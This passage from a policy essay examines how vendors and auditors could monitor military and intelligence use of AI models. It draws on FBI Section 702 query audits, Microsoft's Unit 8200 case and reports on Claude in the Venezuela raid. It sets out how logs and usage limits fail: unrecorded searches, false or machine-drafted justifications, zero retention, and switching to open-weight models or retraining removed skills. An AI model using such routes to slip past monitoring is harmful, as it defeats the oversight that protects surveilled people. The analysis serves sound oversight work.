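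| 5. Downstream records | Who approved each strike, and how long after seeing the list | Which case the profile went into, and what the office did with it | What the engineers built, and whether a person controls its firing |

Any vendor that charges by use needs the first level for its invoices. Classifiers usually process the second level, which may be enough for weapons questions on a public chatbot. A reviewer inside a weapons laboratory also needs the fourth level.

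The third and fourth levels of logging help most in telling forbidden surveillance from permitted surveillance. In the example of the two tables of names, the third level would show that a broker sold the travel bookings and that table A listed 3,000 people. The fourth would show which office ran the match and what reason it gave.

For targeting, much of the useful evidence comes only at the fifth level. In the example of the twelve sites, a truthful statement of purpose would distinguish the staff college from the headquarters. Telling the careful commander from the hurried officer would require the strike approvals.

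The levels also differ in how easily a user can falsify them. The platform records the first three automatically, but the user types in the stated purpose. Strike times and case files are harder to alter because other people create them for other reasons, but they belong to the customer, and they are probably the records an armed force is least willing to show outsiders. Cleared vendor staff or government inspectors could read them, and cryptographic methods could show that nobody had altered them, but neither measure would supply facts that nobody recorded.

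### The FBI's searches under Section 702

The best evidence on stated purposes comes from the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each person. The government also collects messages that Americans send to those foreigners. FBI staff can search their share of the data for a name, phone number or email address. Whether they can lawfully search for an American depends on their reason, which the search term doesn't show.

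Under the rules described in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), an agent running a search must intend to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make finding some reasonably likely, and use terms narrow enough not to pull in much else. A search for an American whose number turned up in a suspected spy's phone could meet these requirements. Routine searches for everyone visiting a building would probably fail, because nothing about any particular visitor suggests that the data holds foreign intelligence.

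The main auditors are lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division. They can't log in to the FBI's systems, so the bureau sends them logs of its searches every week. If they have doubts about an entry, they write to the agent or to the field office's lawyer, and the FBI's internal audit office collects supporting records from the bureau's databases. When the lawyers review a field office, they also interview agents and supervisors. So an audit that starts from the fourth level of record regularly draws on the fifth. The lawyers must report every violation they find to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme.

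For several years the audits found little. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, many of which the auditors attributed to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Agents would use a tool that ran many searches at once to check a whole list of people for damaging information, giving one reason for the entire list. In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau carried them out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court also objected that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the NSA, did not make its staff write down why they expected a search for an American to find foreign intelligence, which left auditors with little to examine.

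The most striking violations that auditors reported came in 2020 and 2021, when agents searched for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol breach of January 6, 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In each case, the agents lacked specific facts suggesting that the data would contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, which the rules then also allowed them to search for. A single search for one of those donors would have looked like any other search for a name.

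### What written reasons achieved

In 2019 the FBI began asking agents to give the reason for a search, but let them pick one from a menu. In 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice amounted to the written statement of facts that the rules required. That autumn the bureau made agents write an explanation in their own words before seeing the results. Some agents found ways to read the results without writing anything, so since September 2023 they have had to write the reason before the search runs.

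The share of audited searches that failed the three tests fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to under 1 per cent in the year from April 2024. The FBI's internal auditors, who used different samples, found that 82 per cent of searches passed in the year to March 2021 and 96 per cent passed in the nine months to March 2022.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought the written reasons had probably contributed, by making agents think about the standard and by giving auditors something to check. It could not say by how much, because the FBI had changed several other things around the same time. In June 2021, for example, the bureau began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches.

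Another change that summer may have mattered more. The FBI's systems had included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent excluded it, and many agents were searching it without knowing. The bureau reversed the default. Its reported searches for Americans fell from about 2.96 million in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 in the following year, though one investigation of foreign hackers had inflated the earlier figure. A military platform could easily do the same by giving the model access to purchased data about people only when a user asks for it. Each request would then leave its own record.

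In April 2024 Congress ordered the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labelled as concerning an American. Over the next year the auditors reviewed about 9,089 of them and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent.

| What was wrong | Searches | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| No valid approval from a lawyer | 49 | Look for the approval form |
| Misspelt name or mistyped number | 37 | Compare the search with the form |
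| Too few facts to expect foreign intelligence | 18 | Judge the written reason, perhaps with the case file |
| Missing or incorrect restriction on the search | 13 | Compare the search with the form |
| Search about the news media without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 | Compare the search with the form |
| Inadequate written reason | 3 | Read it |

A typing error counts as a violation because the agent has no facts about the person the misspelt name belongs to. Comparing two documents also exposed, or could have exposed, most of the other violations. Only 18 searches, or 0.2 per cent of the total, clearly depended on whether the agent had enough reason to look.

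None of the 127 failed the purpose test. This could mean that every agent was looking for foreign intelligence, or that the auditors, who relied partly on the agents' own explanations, could not tell when an agent was not. The auditors did find 44 searches about foreigners that failed the purpose test, but the agents who ran them had only been trying to clear away spam. The court has been sceptical of stated purposes before. When the Justice Department reported in 2021 that the FBI had gone three months without searching for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, the court said this "strains credulity".

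Because specific facts were required, the auditors had something to check without having to infer anyone's intent. A usage limit could include the same requirement. An analyst requesting a profile of an American could be required to enter her reason, what she already knows about him, and where she learned it. A reviewer could then compare her answer with the case file.

Proof of deliberate wrongdoing was even rarer. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI ruled on more than 800 improper searches or groups of searches under its disciplinary procedures. It found negligence in six, and in the same period it referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The Pentagon could read OpenAI's clause on "intentionally" surveilling Americans as covering only deliberate breaches. Under such a limit, an audit of this kind might produce almost no findings.

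Independent auditors seem to be essential. In the year they found 127 violations, field offices themselves reported only four others. Congress's audit office examined a different FBI programme that relies on staff to report their own breaches, and the bureau conceded that self-reporting probably undercounts them (GAO, 2026).

Auditing also had drawbacks. Several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that agents were avoiding searches they ought to run because of the paperwork, the repeated questions and the prospect of what some called "FISA jail". No agent who ran searches admitted to doing this. One mid-sized field office required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those about foreigners, and its staff reported no unreasonable burden.

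The FBI's audit is also small. The 9,089 searches come to about 25 a day, few enough for a team of lawyers to read the explanation for each. A military platform with a million exchanges a day would have to ask for reasons for each project or database rather than each exchange, and audit samples. Sampling works well when violations are fairly common. In one random sample of 498 FBI searches about foreigners, auditors found four violations. If only one exchange in 100,000 were forbidden, as in the earlier example, a sample of 498 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing even one.

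### Searches that nobody recorded

These rates cover only searches that the system recorded. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system that let agents choose from a list of people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read those people's messages. The lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was a search under the law, and that some had probably concerned Americans. But the system had kept no record of these searches, so nobody could audit them. The lawyers reasoned that most had probably met the standard, because the filter only narrowed searches that agents had already made.

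Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* concludes, more harshly, that neither the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 and 2025 nor the compliance rate is known. The article argues for requiring warrants, but the inspector general's account supports it on this point. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper recording. Justice Department lawyers have found other faults of this kind by watching agents use the system. Reviewers of a military platform could do the same, because they can't find missing records by reading the log.

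The surveillance court addressed the programme's yearly renewal in its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) and approved it again on March 17, 2026. The 2026 opinion is secret, but The American Prospect (2026) relays a New York Times report that the judge objected to tools agencies had built to process the raw messages. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours warrants, press reports describe a second filter at the FBI and similar tools at the NSA and the CIA.

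If those reports are right, the latest official figures are incomplete too. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports 7,413 FBI searches in the year to November 2025, up from 5,518. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent for the searches the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed.

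Congress let Section 702 lapse at the end of June 12, 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). Collection continues because the government may keep acting under an existing court order for up to a year after the order is issued, in this case until March 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. The administration's own deadline for releasing the 2026 opinion passed on September 13, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026). In late October, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to conceal misconduct, in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain the opinion.

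A high compliance rate doesn't show that the searches are lawful, either. A federal court in New York has held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for certain searches of this data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. Under that ruling, a search could pass all three of the FBI's tests and still be unconstitutional.

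### How Microsoft found out about Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of a military customer's service based on much sparser records. On August 6 the Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in both the company and Israeli intelligence. They reported that by July the Israeli military held about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or roughly 200 million hours of audio.

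In May Microsoft announced that a review of the Israeli military's use of its technology had found no evidence that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August reports it ordered a new review, overseen by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25 Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions involved, citing its rule against helping anyone conduct mass surveillance of civilians.

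According to Smith, the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

These records resembled those at the first level but also included staff correspondence. Judging by volume alone, the thousands of terabytes in a Dutch data centre could have been drone video or office backups. The reporters supplied a specific claim about who was storing what and where, and the company could then check parts of it against its accounts. A similar leak from a classified American network is less likely because the source could go to prison.

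Microsoft's decision may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that, according to intelligence sources, it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### What Anthropic knew about the Venezuela raid

Less is known about how Anthropic learned of Claude's reported part in the January 2026 American raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. According to a senior administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval, because troops had shot people during the raid.

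Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its industry partners outside routine technical conversations. The unnamed official was on the other side of a contract dispute, and Anthropic had good reason to avoid appearing to pry into operations. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right or how the company first heard of the matter.

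Neither account mentions a log or an alert from a classifier, which fits Anthropic's later statement to the D.C. Circuit that it could not see classified use. The public also doesn't know what Claude did in the raid. A raid by soldiers would not obviously breach either of the limits Anthropic kept, so even a complete log might have recorded no forbidden use.

### How a log can fail

Auditors need old records. The 2024 law gave the Justice Department 180 days to review each FBI search. If a platform deleted its exchanges after 30 days, auditors working on that schedule would often find them gone. Some vendors offer commercial customers *zero data retention*, meaning they store no text after the model answers. A classifier can still screen each exchange as it happens, but nobody can reread the exchange later if a newspaper or court raises a question.

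The retention terms for OpenAI's classified deployment are not public. OpenAI's published clauses give no retention period, and the government blacked out the contract's section on oversight. Some critics believed the deployment involved zero retention. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called zero retention a real issue that the company already handles in biology and cybersecurity, but he did not say what this contract provides. The Pentagon may keep its own copies, which would help a government inspector but not necessarily OpenAI.

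There is a reasonable case for deleting logged text, since foreign spies would want an archive of everything that intelligence analysts have asked. A platform could delete the text fairly soon and keep less revealing facts for years, such as the project number, the database queried and the number of people affected.

If an office writes "force protection" on every request, the phrase doesn't help an auditor tell forbidden requests from permitted ones. The FBI's menu of reasons had the same weakness. Having people write their own reasons works better, partly because it makes them think, but language models could undo that benefit by writing the reason for every lookup. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's internal audit office was already exploring machine learning to help agents draft compliant reasons.

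Users also enter false information, by mistake or on purpose. In 2021, auditors found more than 60,000 FBI searches with the wrong label, and over 90 per cent of these were searches for Americans that agents had not marked as such. Many came from batch jobs that staff had run carelessly. But one employee deliberately mislabelled a search to see the results without writing a reason. The search itself met the standard, but the FBI punished the employee for the false label.

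The log should also record refused requests. The FBI's Deputy Director turned down a few sensitive searches, but the bureau kept no count of them, so the inspector general could not learn what the agents who requested them had wanted to do. On a military platform, a series of refused requests might show that somebody was trying one wording after another.

The platform's log does not show what happens to a summary after an analyst pastes it into a briefing or reads it out over the telephone. The platform could record every export and attach a reference number to the file, so that a reviewer could ask where the file went. This would fail if the analyst retyped a short summary instead of exporting it.

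Users can also take the work to another model. After ChatGPT refused a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, that user apparently carried on mainly with locally run models. The Pentagon has several vendors to choose from, and could also use an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and run without a vendor. A reviewer who sees only one system may mistake this move for better behaviour. Reported FBI searches for Americans fell by more than 99 per cent in three years, but during at least part of that time agents were also using a filter whose uses nobody counted.

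### Limiting what the model can do

The framework that Alex Turner drafted for Google restricts how a model can be used where the vendor would see no log, rather than relying on recognising misuse. It allows work that might involve targeting or profiling only where the vendor can monitor the system and suspend the service, either on the vendor's own cloud or on the customer's premises with a permanent connection. On *air-gapped* systems, which are physically cut off from outside networks, the customer could use a model only for applications on an approved list, such as logistics, translation, predicting machine breakdowns, and transcribing speech.

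The model on an air-gapped system would also have to be narrow. A vendor that built it from a general model would have to remove its other abilities, for instance by *unlearning* (further training meant to erase a skill) or *ablation* (disabling the parts of the model that a skill depends on). The licence would expire after 12 months unless the vendor renewed it.

The restriction's great advantage is that a reviewer can test it before delivery without seeing secrets. Testers could give a translation model the files on the twelve sites and ask it to rank the sites. If it still can't rank them after determined attempts, no classifier has to distinguish a war game from a strike. If Anthropic could not monitor Claude on Maven, the rule would also have kept Claude out of targeting there.

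The approved list is less reassuring for surveillance. Translation was one of the four ordinary jobs behind the map of 40,000 people, and a unit with millions of recorded phone calls would want them transcribed before almost anything else. Narrow models can translate and transcribe, and a database can combine the results. The restriction therefore works best against tasks that need broad judgement from a single model, such as scoring citizens for loyalty. The list also includes "planning", which could cover a supply convoy or a raid.

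A customer that holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, could train the removed skills back in. The framework allows for this and requires only that retraining be less worthwhile than getting a general model elsewhere. That is a fairly easy test to pass when capable open-weight models are available, because few people would repair a stripped-down translation model when they could download something better. But they could then use the other model for the forbidden work, so the vendor would have kept its own product out of that work without preventing it.

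Expiry is also hard to enforce on a machine that the vendor can't reach. The customer could ignore the date or, if it holds the weights, remove a software lock. Renewal still gives the vendor some influence, since a customer that wants next year's model has a reason to keep to the terms.

The Pentagon would probably object that isolated units often have the greatest need for a general model. A submarine can't always connect to a data centre, and its crew might have a permitted use for help with targeting, which the restriction would block along with forbidden uses. The restriction would do much less harm where the work is already narrow. A depot that predicts when helicopter gearboxes will fail loses little if its model can't write about people, and a reviewer would have far less reason to read the model's exchanges.
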